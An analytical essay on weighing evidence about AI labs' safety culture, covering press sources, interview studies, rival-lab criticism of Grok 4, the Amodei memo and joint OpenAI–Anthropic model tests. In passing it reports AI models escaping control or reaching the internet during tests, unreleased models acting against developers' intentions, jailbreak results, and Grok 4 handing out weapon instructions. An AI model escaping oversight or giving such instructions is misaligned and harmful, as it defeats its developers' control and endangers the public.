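OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither disputed that many employees held the view. This is only weak support for the claim, because a spokesperson who had not surveyed the staff could hardly have denied it with confidence.

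Company documents can confirm a related claim, that stronger unreleased models exist. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But the company said it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release. The existence of an unreleased model therefore doesn't indicate that employees fear it.

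Axios also publishes news that the labs want published. OpenAI told Axios first that month that it was slowing the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Some of the November sources may also have spoken with approval, since investors might welcome news that a lab's internal models are far more powerful than its public ones. The complaint that executives had lost touch with the risks is less likely to have come from an approved source.

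An earlier article, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), quoted "a source familiar" on "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. So Axios was hearing of such worries three months before November, but the same person may have been the source both times.

A few more numbers would have made the November claim much easier to check. Axios could have written, for example, that 15 of its 26 sources were current employees, that nine of the 15 had tested a particular model, and that seven of the nine opposed releasing it with its existing safeguards. Such counts would not normally identify anyone, and each company could check them against its own records and staff. A leaked internal poll with a high response rate would be even better.

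### Publishers' and reporters' interests

Some publishers have contracts with the companies they cover. Condé Nast, which owns the *New Yorker* and WIRED, has a deal that lets OpenAI use its articles, as Remnick mentioned while interviewing Farrow and Marantz. The *Financial Times* signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI in April 2024, and in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay for new Axios newsrooms in four American cities.

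A publisher that wants to keep this income has a reason to soften its coverage of OpenAI. All three nevertheless published damaging articles afterward: the *Financial Times* on shortened safety tests, the *New Yorker* on Altman and Axios on employees' fears. The money could still have led editors to turn down other stories without readers knowing.

Other interests favor harsher coverage. The *New York Times*, which published Daniel Kokotajlo's complaints about OpenAI, has been suing the company for copyright infringement since December 2023. Farrow told *The Verge* that he and many other authors he knew belonged to a class action against Anthropic over its use of their books. His part in that lawsuit would matter if he investigated Anthropic, but it can't explain his criticism of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

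Grants can create similar conflicts. Future Perfect, the section of Vox that published Kelsey Piper's articles on OpenAI's exit agreements, discloses that the BEMC Foundation partly funds it and that the foundation's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Vox's parent company announced its own deal with OpenAI 12 days after the first of those articles. A reader could suspect Vox of bias for or against OpenAI, but neither interest changes the wording of the exit documents or who signed them.

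A lab can also buy a media outlet. While the *New Yorker* was fact-checking its article, OpenAI acquired TBPN, a talk show about the technology industry. Farrow said this gave the company more direct control over the conversation. An interview with an OpenAI executive on TBPN is best treated as a company statement unless the hosts can show they are free to ask hostile questions.

### The OpenAI Files

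Two advocacy groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* on 18 June 2025, a website that collects criticism of OpenAI's leadership, safety record and plan to restructure as a more conventional business. According to the Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the website draws on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees.

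"Sources" means something different in the "OpenAI Files" report than in Hao's or Farrow's work. According to Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, the report's sources include legal complaints, social media posts, news articles and open letters, and the media had already published much of the information. Two hundred published items can come from far fewer witnesses. For example, many articles about the exit agreements may all rely on the documents that Vox obtained.

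The groups said they wanted lawmakers to act and OpenAI to keep its limits on investors' profits, and the press release accuses Altman of having "repeatedly lied to board members". They had reason to collect complaints but not to look for contented employees. Their selection therefore adds to the bias already in the articles and statements that the Files collect. Even if every entry is accurate, the collection can't show how common such problems were or how OpenAI compared with other labs.

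The Files are useful as an index because they can lead a reader to a court filing or letter that would otherwise take hours to find. The reader then has to trace each claim to its origin. Nolan's article about the Files quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman should not have "the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence. The quotation comes from an article by Hao in *The Atlantic*, and nearly the same words appear in the *New Yorker* investigation by Farrow and Marantz. Unless Farrow and Marantz had their own witness or document, all three versions depend on whoever told Hao.

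## Academic interviews and fieldwork with AI practitioners

Academic researchers who interview AI practitioners often explain how they found their interviewees and drew conclusions from the transcripts. They also often publish their questions and the number of people who refused to talk, which reporters rarely do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 on "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI systems.

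Interviews are by far the most common method in the review, used in 106 studies with 27 participants on average, compared with 28 studies that used surveys and 26 that used workshops. Only three studies involved observing and questioning people while they worked, and only two included controlled experiments. Most of this research therefore relies, as news stories do, on what employees are willing to say about their employer.

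### What the studies keep finding

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies prioritize building and launching products over responsible AI. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and evaluations that have to fit into whatever time the product schedule leaves. More than 120 papers also find that even the people assigned to this work often lack the training for it.

Deng and colleagues see progress too. In the earlier studies, developers often tested a system for bias only because one of them cared, or after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, practitioners have more often described set procedures and dedicated jobs. Most of this evidence comes from different people at different times, so part of the change could come from who agreed to take part. Vaast avoided that problem by returning in 2023 to 26 practitioners from a 2020 study, who also thought companies had come to treat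 AI ethics as more important.

A finding that appears in three-quarters of the papers does not necessarily hold at three-quarters of the companies. Researchers recruit at the same conferences and through the same acquaintances, so some practitioners may appear in several studies. Because the papers leave out names and employers, nobody outside the research teams can tell how many of the findings are independent.

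Few of these studies cover frontier labs. Most concern older kinds of AI that classify or predict, and Deng and colleagues call work on generative AI "substantially under-studied". They list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places researchers should study next.

### How one study questioned frontier lab researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs and four who had left one. Every interview drew on the same 14 core questions, and the interviewer could add follow-ups. Participants could skip questions and review their quotes before publication.

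Researchers "code" interview transcripts by labelling each passage with the point it makes, such as "limited compute", and then count the transcripts in which each label occurs. Ideally, a second person codes the same transcripts separately to show how much the labels depend on one reader's judgement. The paper acknowledges that its first author developed the codes alone. The team had Claude classify the anonymized transcripts to produce the figures in the paper's charts, although Claude's maker, Anthropic, was one of the labs whose researchers took part.

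Classifying answers differently can change a result considerably. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. In the results section, only half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected this, and six others gave mixed answers. The larger figure may include most of those six.

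The paper reports that 182 people were invited, so readers can calculate how much the people who didn't take part could change the results, as they can for an anonymous survey. Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on the views of those who didn't take part. Ten participants came through referrals and contacts from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People in those circles probably worry about such risks more than the average researcher, although the team tried to counter this by asking participants to recommend people who disagreed with them.

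Eleven current and former lab employees are too small a sample for comparing labs, and their anonymity would prevent it anyway. The paper also appeared six months after the last interview, whereas a leak can reach the public within a day. None of the participants could have commented on the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### Ethics staff without the power to stop a launch

Studies of large technology companies give more detail about what happens to objections. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork and 17 interviews at companies with more than 1,000 employees. It examines "ethics owners", the people responsible for bringing ethics into the work of the whole company. Ethics owners had to translate outside criticism into procedures the company could use, and usually into its existing measures of success. One said employees were rewarded for revenue, launches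 and clicks. Another said ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money".

Metcalf and colleagues concluded that three older commitments in the industry could absorb its commitment to ethics: meritocracy (trust in the judgement of the most talented people), technological solutionism (the belief that problems have technical fixes) and market fundamentalism (the belief that markets should decide what gets built).

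*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners who worked on fairness and accountability. Their most common complaints were that nobody was accountable for results, that incentives rewarded the wrong things, and that decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure. One recommendation from a workshop on the early findings was to let people at several levels of a company veto a project.

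Ethics staff who cannot veto a product have to persuade the people building it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Some avoided the word "ethics" and told product teams that they had come to improve the product. An interviewee the paper calls Dave left a job because he expected to be the one who noticed a serious problem just before a launch, and would then "basically need to be the whistle-blower" without any protection. He said people in his position were often too junior to make such decisions.

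This agrees closely with what insiders have said about frontier labs. Jan Leike's team at OpenAI was responsible for controlling future AI systems, but executives could refuse it computing power. The sources are largely independent, so their agreement carries some weight. Dave and Leike had different jobs and worried about different harms, and Ali and colleagues published their study a year before Leike resigned.

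Ali and colleagues also found that most ethics workers had no formal review process, whereas privacy and security staff often did. A minority described mandatory assessments that could send a risky product to a committee. Companies can still bypass a committee, as when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without going through OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board.

### Who actually decides

Interviewees disagree about who has the power that ethics staff lack. Ali's interviewees thought that product managers, who set a product's priorities and schedule, made the important decisions. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reports that software engineers in *It's about power*, a 2023 study by David Gray Widder and colleagues, thought the same. In Smith and colleagues' own 25 interviews and survey with 303 responses, product managers described themselves as "guardrails" who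 uphold standards that leaders set, not as "gatekeepers" who decide alone.

Each group says the power lies with people above it. Product managers have a reason to say this, since people who don't make the decisions can't be blamed for them. But both they and the ethics staff may be right, if a product manager can refuse a junior colleague but not a vice president. An insider who blames "management" may know only the level directly above. Records of who approved a launch would be better evidence than more interviews with lower-level staff.

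Smith and colleagues found that some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed and company principles were clear. They used logistic regression, which normally compares odds. If the figure is an odds ratio, a practice's chance of happening could rise from 10% to about 61%. The survey can't prove that the leaders caused the difference, because careful companies may hire both careful product managers and careful executives.

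Some members of a team can object more easily than others. Widder and colleagues studied this "license to critique" in *Power and Play* (2024) and, according to the summary in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), found it unevenly distributed among team members. Two colleagues could therefore honestly describe the same team differently, one as open and the other as intimidating.

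The fieldwork complicates insider accounts most when they blame particular executives. Ali's ethics workers mostly found their colleagues agreeable, but launch dates, targets for user engagement and reorganizations stopped them. An intern whom the paper calls James had three bosses in three months, and with each change a team could lose the allies it had spent months winning over. Replacing a chief executive would not remove these obstacles unless the new one also changed the targets and schedules.

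Professional and institutional background, as well as commercial pressure, can affect which ethical concerns practitioners act on. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who designed or governed AI systems against human trafficking, some of them in law enforcement or research. Nearly everyone in that field shares a moral purpose, yet the participants still narrowed or postponed some ethical concerns because their professions and institutions led them to notice different harms. Employees of a lab founded to make AI safe could likewise be sincere about safety and still overlook a risk that its researchers are not trained to see.

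### What lab employees say about their leaders

The frontier lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described lab culture more favorably than most resignation statements do. All of them took seriously the possibility of AI improving itself and said they regularly discussed it at work. One was impressed that leaders "talk openly" about such worries and encourage employees to think about them. Another said that people at the top encouraged these conversations, and that academics avoided them for fear of losing funding.

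These remarks can be reconciled with the fear of retaliation in other insider accounts. An employee can be free to chat with colleagues about whether AI could end the world, which does the company no harm, and still damage a career by asking for a launch to be delayed. Field asked about AI research and its risks, not about what happens to someone who tries to stop a product. The participants also knew that readers might guess which labs they worked for, and those who still worked at one had a reason to be polite about it.

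The study also found that lab researchers were more likely to see a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Some participants attributed the difference to lab researchers' first-hand experience of rapid progress. Others said that "deep believers" tend to join labs and that labs have investors to impress. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, because nobody interviewed the same people before and after they joined a lab.

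Beliefs can also spread outside the workplace. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe four ways a community of people concerned about AI safety develops and passes on its ideas: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Employees of competing labs may belong to this community, so working for different companies doesn't make their forecasts independent.

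### Who lets the researchers in

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and four of those who agreed would not be recorded. The study probably missed many people at the most secretive companies, which are the ones outsiders most want to learn about.

Researchers can learn more with a company's help. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) examines how developers at a small AI startup responded to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Jarvers was the startup's AI governance officer. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes a study that a software company commissioned of its own employees. Both papers disclose these ties.

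| Study | Tie to a company | Stated safeguard or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | One of the four researchers worked at Google | The lead researcher, from Stanford, conducted every interview |
| Rakova and colleagues | Researchers worked at Accenture and Spotify, among others | The paper lists their employers |
| Smith and colleagues | A large technology company sent the invitation to its employees and partners | The company would not see the data |
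| Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos | One researcher worked for the startup, and its technology chief approved the project | An outsider helped to run the workshop, and an academic supervised the methods |
| Verì | The company commissioned the study, and one employee conducted every interview | Managers did not get the interview summaries to correct |

The promise to Smith's participants protects what they said, but the company still influenced who heard about the study. A company that distributes an invitation has probably also decided that it can accept the results. Smith and colleagues reduced this problem by recruiting through other channels too, but they do not name the company.

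Jarvers could see things that outsiders rarely do. The developers at the startup cared about legal requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded those meant for outside verification as box-ticking. But they said this in front of the colleague responsible for the rules, so some may have been more polite than they felt. The paper says its aims did not conflict with the company's interests, because the project tested a method of working and did not try to show that the startup complied with the law. Research into whether the startup had hidden a dangerous defect would have been much harder to combine with a job there.

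In Verì's study, an employee asked colleagues whether they knew the company's policy on AI. Of the 65 who answered, 59 knew of no policy or were unclear about its details. They had little reason to exaggerate their ignorance to a colleague, so the finding is fairly credible for the people interviewed. Verì could not calculate a response rate from the records, and warns that the answers do not show whether a policy existed.

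Companies can also influence research by reviewing manuscripts before publication. They have a legitimate interest in removing trade secrets, but they can use the same review to remove embarrassing findings. Many of Ali's interviewees mentioned as a warning Timnit Gebru, whose departure from Google in 2020 followed a dispute with managers over a paper about the risks of large language models. Ali and colleagues disclose that one of them worked at Google but do not say whether the company read the manuscript. The published version contains criticism, but readers can't tell whether an earlier draft was harsher.

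Academic papers could state in two sentences who outside the research team read the draft and what changes they asked for. This would be a safeguard comparable to the newsroom rule against company approval.

Researchers with industry jobs are not always lenient toward companies. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the 2026 review worked at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they reviewed. They recommend that companies give responsible AI more staff and authority, which would benefit their own profession. The ethics workers interviewed share this interest and would probably call their teams too small even at a company that staffed them generously.

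Anonymity persuades people to talk, but it also makes their claims about their companies hard for outsiders to contradict. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director, called Siva in the paper, who said that ethical problems had never surfaced around a launch because the company was "well-managed". The researchers noted that academics had repeatedly criticized the same part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, but the paper could not name the company, so nobody else can compare Siva's statement with the criticism.

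### How far the findings apply to frontier labs

Some frontier labs are part of the kind of company these researchers studied. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and Meta builds its models alongside its social networks. Anthropic and OpenAI are now comparable in size to the smaller companies in Ali's study, the smallest of which had about 6,000 employees. Both have investors, competitors and launch dates, and OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety teams. The review found that startups usually have even more trouble finding time and money for responsible AI than large companies do, so a lab's being new is no reason to expect it to do better.

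Finding evidence for a concern is likely to be even harder at a frontier lab. James, the intern, had to look for proof that a harmful feature would cost the company more money than restricting it, and never saw anyone find it. A safety researcher who fears that a future model will escape control has even less evidence, because it hasn't happened yet.

However, safety work has a much higher status at some frontier labs than ethics work had at the companies in these studies. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology firms about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. That result seems unlikely at Anthropic, whose chief executive signs public letters about AI risk. Prominent safety researchers can also find work at a competitor quickly, as Leike did, and their employers know it, which gives them much more leverage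 than an ethics worker whom few colleagues have heard of.

The work also differs. Many studies concern fairness, which a team can measure in a finished product for different groups of users. Frontier labs also have to decide how to train and contain systems whose abilities they don't fully know in advance. Findings about deadlines and authority probably transfer better than findings about particular tools. Deng and colleagues leave the question open, but expect that the pace and high stakes at frontier labs may produce distinct problems.

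The research makes it easier to believe a complaint that a lab's safety team lacks resources, because people in similar jobs report the same thing almost everywhere. For the same reason, the complaint is less useful for judging that lab. Suppose such teams complain at nine out of ten companies with a poor safety culture and at seven out of ten with a sound one. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3, so a reader who thought a poor culture was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 56% after hearing the complaint. A report that executives had overruled a committee with the formal power to stop a launch would be more informative, because few of the companies in these studies had given anyone that power.

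## Criticism of one lab by researchers at another

Critics at a competing lab, unlike most academic researchers, can name the company they criticize. They do similar work themselves, so they know which precautions are feasible and roughly how much staff time and delay those precautions involve.

But these researchers also compete for staff, customers and reputation with the lab they criticize. A safety researcher who calls another lab careless in effect advertises their own, even without meaning to. Their employer will seldom object, so they risk little by criticizing, and the criticism isn't a statement against interest. They usually see only what the other lab makes public, such as its models, documents and executives' statements. Unless they have friends there, they know no more than a well-informed outsider about who argued against a launch or why the objection failed.

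### Grok 4's missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, in the same week that an earlier version of the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, responded with a thread that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #125*. He called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". There was no system card, he wrote, meaning the report in which a lab describes a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. He found it unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, and said the model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he thought amplified emotional dependence on chatbots.

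Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch Grok 4 without documenting any safety tests, Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Marks went further than Barak by writing that other labs "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", while xAI "does not".

| Allegation | Critic | How outsiders could check it | Result |
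|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 had no system card | Both | Look for one | True until 20 August |
| Other leading labs publish such cards | Both | Compare their releases | Mostly true, though OpenAI and Google had published some late |
| Grok 4 gave dangerous advice | Barak | Ask it | Other users' tests supported him |
| It was unclear whether xAI had done safety training | Barak | See what xAI had published | True then; xAI later said that it had |
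| xAI did not assess safety before launch | Marks | Obtain xAI's test records | An xAI adviser denied it; unresolved |

There was evidence beyond either man's word that the card was missing. Willison, who works for none of these labs, had noticed at launch that Grok 4 lacked one. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) reports asking xAI whether a card existed and getting no answer. Nolan also points out that xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. xAI had therefore broken its own commitment as well as departed from its competitors' custom.

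Barak's claim about dangerous advice was almost as easy to check. Mowshowitz describes a user who paid $30 for access, asked for a chemical weapon by its NATO code and received several pages of instructions. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for its cloud customers, warns that the company's own tests found the model "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and offered them. Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, but it was also selling access to Grok 4, so the warning could have reduced its own sales.

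Marks claimed that xAI had not assessed safety, but he had no way of seeing whether it had. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it was "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Hendrycks probably knew more than Marks, but he also had a reason to defend xAI. The missing card did not help decide between them, because xAI could have run tests and kept the results private.

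### What xAI published afterwards

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. In it, xAI says it gave the model safety training and reports that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of a large set of harmful requests. But these results are for the versions "now available to our customers", with the safeguards in place by August. The card gives no dates for the tests, so it doesn't settle what xAI had measured by 9 July.

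It does answer another of Marks's questions, whether the results would call for additional safeguards. On a test about laboratory work with viruses, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI said it had added filters against biological weapons because of such abilities. For six weeks, the public had no account of a risk that xAI thought serious enough to need special filters.

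*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, doubted that xAI's safeguards worked. About a week after the Grok 4 model card came out, the model still gave the procedure for making the nerve agent sarin when asked plainly, though it soon stopped. The post also noted that xAI had removed the name of an outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, from the card a day or two after publication without changing the card's date.

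The rivals' criticism may have hurried xAI, but the company was under other pressure too. It had published a draft risk framework in February and promised an update within three months, so it was already late. On 21 July, members of Congress wrote to Musk about Grok's antisemitic posts. Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), called xAI's failure to take reasonable precautions "reckless".

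xAI kept publishing cards after that. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, the company says it evaluated the model "prior to release", and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November. By the end of December, xAI (2025) had a new framework that it said complied with California's transparency law. Publishing a document that the law requires is weak evidence that a company's attitude has changed.

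The documents did make later criticism more precise. The August framework allowed xAI to release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A week later, as the AI Lab Watch writer pointed out, xAI released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern for a model meant for coding, but the framework contained no exception for coding models. xAI had published both the limit and the result, so any reader could see the breach.

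### What the critics admitted

Barak wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked at a competitor, and insisted that "it's not about competition". Disclosing an interest helps readers but isn't an admission of fault. He also listed OpenAI among the labs that at least publish a card with each model, although OpenAI had released some models before their cards were ready.

Marks acknowledged that OpenAI and Google "have issues" with their safety evaluations, but both are competitors of Anthropic, so this didn't reflect badly on his own employer. In the posts that Mowshowitz and Al-Sibai quote, neither Marks nor Barak admitted a specific failing at his own company. Barak came closest when he mentioned "the worst issues we currently have for emotional dependencies", where "we" presumably included OpenAI. This doesn't weaken what they wrote about the card, but it makes their posts a one-sided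 basis for comparing the labs.

### Documents and motives

A false claim that a public document is missing would embarrass the critic within minutes, because anyone at the other lab could post a link to the document. Suppose a rival would make the claim with probability 0.3 if the document were missing and 0.003 if it were public. The likelihood ratio is 100, so a reader who was 50% sure the document was missing should be 99% sure after hearing the claim, before looking for the document.

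A claim that the other lab's leaders don't care about safety carries no such risk. A rival who believes in their own employer's approach might make it with probability 0.4 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. That ratio of about 1.3 should move the same reader only from 50% to 57%.

Critics who used to work at the lab they are criticizing, such as former OpenAI employees now at Anthropic, deserve more weight, but only on what they saw before leaving. Rosie Campbell conceded in court that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's, but she was speaking about xAI as an outsider.

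### Amodei on OpenAI's Pentagon deal

Dario Amodei of Anthropic once worked at OpenAI. In late February 2026, Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed because the company wanted its contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal, which accepted that wording, but it said it had made clear that domestic surveillance would be unlawful.

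That Friday, according to The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026), Amodei told employees that OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* describes a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees and gives his estimate as "80% safety theater". Nolan reports that he also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and OpenAI's staff "gullible". According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal*, he claimed that OpenAI had cared about placating its employees while Anthropic had cared about preventing abuses.

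Amodei was well placed to judge the contract because Anthropic had just been negotiating over the same phrase. Outsiders could also follow the objection. The US government treats some bulk purchases of commercial data about its citizens as legal, so a contract that excludes only unlawful surveillance might permit them.

OpenAI conceded part of this the day before the memo became public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was adding an explicit ban on using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that Altman called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy". This admission was against OpenAI's interest, so it is better evidence of a gap in the contract than anything Amodei wrote. But it doesn't show that Altman had lied or that OpenAI only wanted to calm its staff, because a company that signs an agreement within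 hours can leave a gap through haste.

Amodei's years at OpenAI give these accusations little support. He had left about five years earlier, so he could describe how Altman behaved while he was there but had not seen how OpenAI decided on this deal. His low opinion of Altman may also have led him to assume the worst. As critics of the memo pointed out, many OpenAI employees had backed Anthropic's position in open letters, which makes his remark about gullible staff less convincing.

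Anthropic also gained from the contrast with OpenAI. Its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days of Anthropic's refusal, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The same article reports that Anthropic had recently narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, a change OpenAI could have criticized in a hostile memo.

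On 5 March Amodei apologized "for the tone" of the memo. He said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not specifically retract the charge that Altman had lied, but readers have little reason to rely on a charge he disowned as hasty. Altman replied indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. He seemed to be responding to Amodei's accusation that Altman had offered Trump "dictator-style praise", and he did not address the claims about the contract.

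### Tests with shared access

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more careful form of criticism in early summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. They published the results together that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

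OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On questions that tend to provoke invented answers, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and invented more answers. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust of the OpenAI models, and the other three more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

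Both labs thus published results favorable to a competitor, which makes their unfavorable findings more credible. They also described their methods, so readers can look for bias. For example, OpenAI disclosed that people had developed some of its prompts by attacking particular models and then replayed them on others, which may have favored Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for an automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI warned against "sweeping claims", and Anthropic's team called the science of such tests "new and far from mature".

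OpenAI accepted that Anthropic had found room for improvement and said that GPT-5, released earlier that month, was already better in several of these areas. The findings were about the models' behavior, so neither company had to defend its motives.

Each lab knew that the other would soon publish a report on its models, which discourages unfair attacks but may also discourage harsh criticism that is fair. The tests also could not show how long either lab had tested its models before launch, or whether anyone on its staff could have stopped the release, because the models were already on sale.

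### The disagreement over pausing

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on whether they needed to pause work on their strongest models. Anthropic published a 186-page report saying no pause would be necessary if it followed the safeguards described there. Days later, Axios reports, OpenAI paused some of its work. The company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions.

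Each position implied a criticism of the other lab. OpenAI's pause raised the question of why Anthropic was continuing, while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause. Outsiders could read Anthropic's safeguards but couldn't test whether they worked on models that only its staff could use. There was reason for doubt, because Anthropic's models had recently gained unauthorized access to other systems during testing, after someone accidentally connected them to the internet.

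The pause is ambiguous evidence about culture. A lab may pause because its leaders are willing to accept a delay, or because its models are behaving worse than a competitor's. If OpenAI's models were less well aligned than Anthropic's, OpenAI had more reason to pause, and Anthropic's decision to continue would not show that it was less careful. Both companies were also preparing to go public, so both had reason to appear in control. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who had testified that Altman kept the board poorly informed, called the pause a positive sign. She had no obvious wish to flatter him, but she too was judging from outside.

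Mutual tests like those of 2025 could have settled part of the disagreement, but only if each lab had let its main competitor examine its unreleased models.

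## How companies answer damaging accounts

The accused company has its own test logs, launch records and messages, while a researcher at a competing lab has to judge mostly from what the company publishes. The company is usually best placed to show that an accusation is false, so its reply, or its failure to reply, is evidence.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a lab cut its safety tests to nine days, and a reader thinks the report is probably right. If the tests really lasted six weeks, the lab can say so and give the dates. If they lasted nine days, giving false dates is risky, because an employee could leak the calendar or a court could order the lab to produce it. A statement that the lab "takes safety seriously" carries no such risk, since nobody can disprove it. A denial with dates should therefore make the reader doubt the report more than a general statement about safety does.

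| Reply | Probability if the report is true | Probability if it is false | Reader's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific denial, with dates | 0.05 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Vague reassurance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 77% |
| Silence | 0.3 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Admission | 0.15 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

Vague reassurance or silence from a company makes a damaging account slightly more likely to be true, because a company with a good answer is less likely to respond that way. A specific denial makes the account much less likely to be true, but companies sometimes issue false denials, as Microsoft did about the Bing test in India.

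### Kinds of reply

Some companies admit the main fact, as Altman did about the clause in OpenAI's exit agreements and Meta did about its chatbot guidelines, but in most replies companies admit less.

| Kind of reply | Example | What the company concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Specific denial | OpenAI said it had not opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law | Only that it had commented on the bill |
| Non-denial | Asked whether its policy on equity had changed, OpenAI said, "This statement reflects reality" | Nothing openly, but it leaves the claim unchallenged |
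| Denial of a claim nobody made | Accused of using subpoenas to intimidate a critic, OpenAI said it was not suing him | That it sent the subpoenas |
| Appeal to policy or record | Anthropic responded to Jacob Coxon's warning by praising its own safeguards | Nothing |
| Dispute over context | Meta and Anthropic blamed a contractor when their models got online during tests | That the incidents happened |
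| Attack on the source's motive | Meta said a former employee wanted "to sell books" | Nothing |
| Change of policy without admission | OpenAI promised more time for safety tests but denied having cut corners | By implication, that the old schedule was a problem |
| Silence | xAI did not answer when a reporter asked whether Grok 4 had a system card | Nothing |
| Legal action | Meta took the author of a critical memoir to arbitration | Nothing about the events in the book |

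Even a specific denial can depend on how one word is interpreted. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards" on SB 53, according to The Decoder. Anyone who has the comments can check what OpenAI asked for, but if a company requests enough changes to a bill, critics can reasonably call that opposition.

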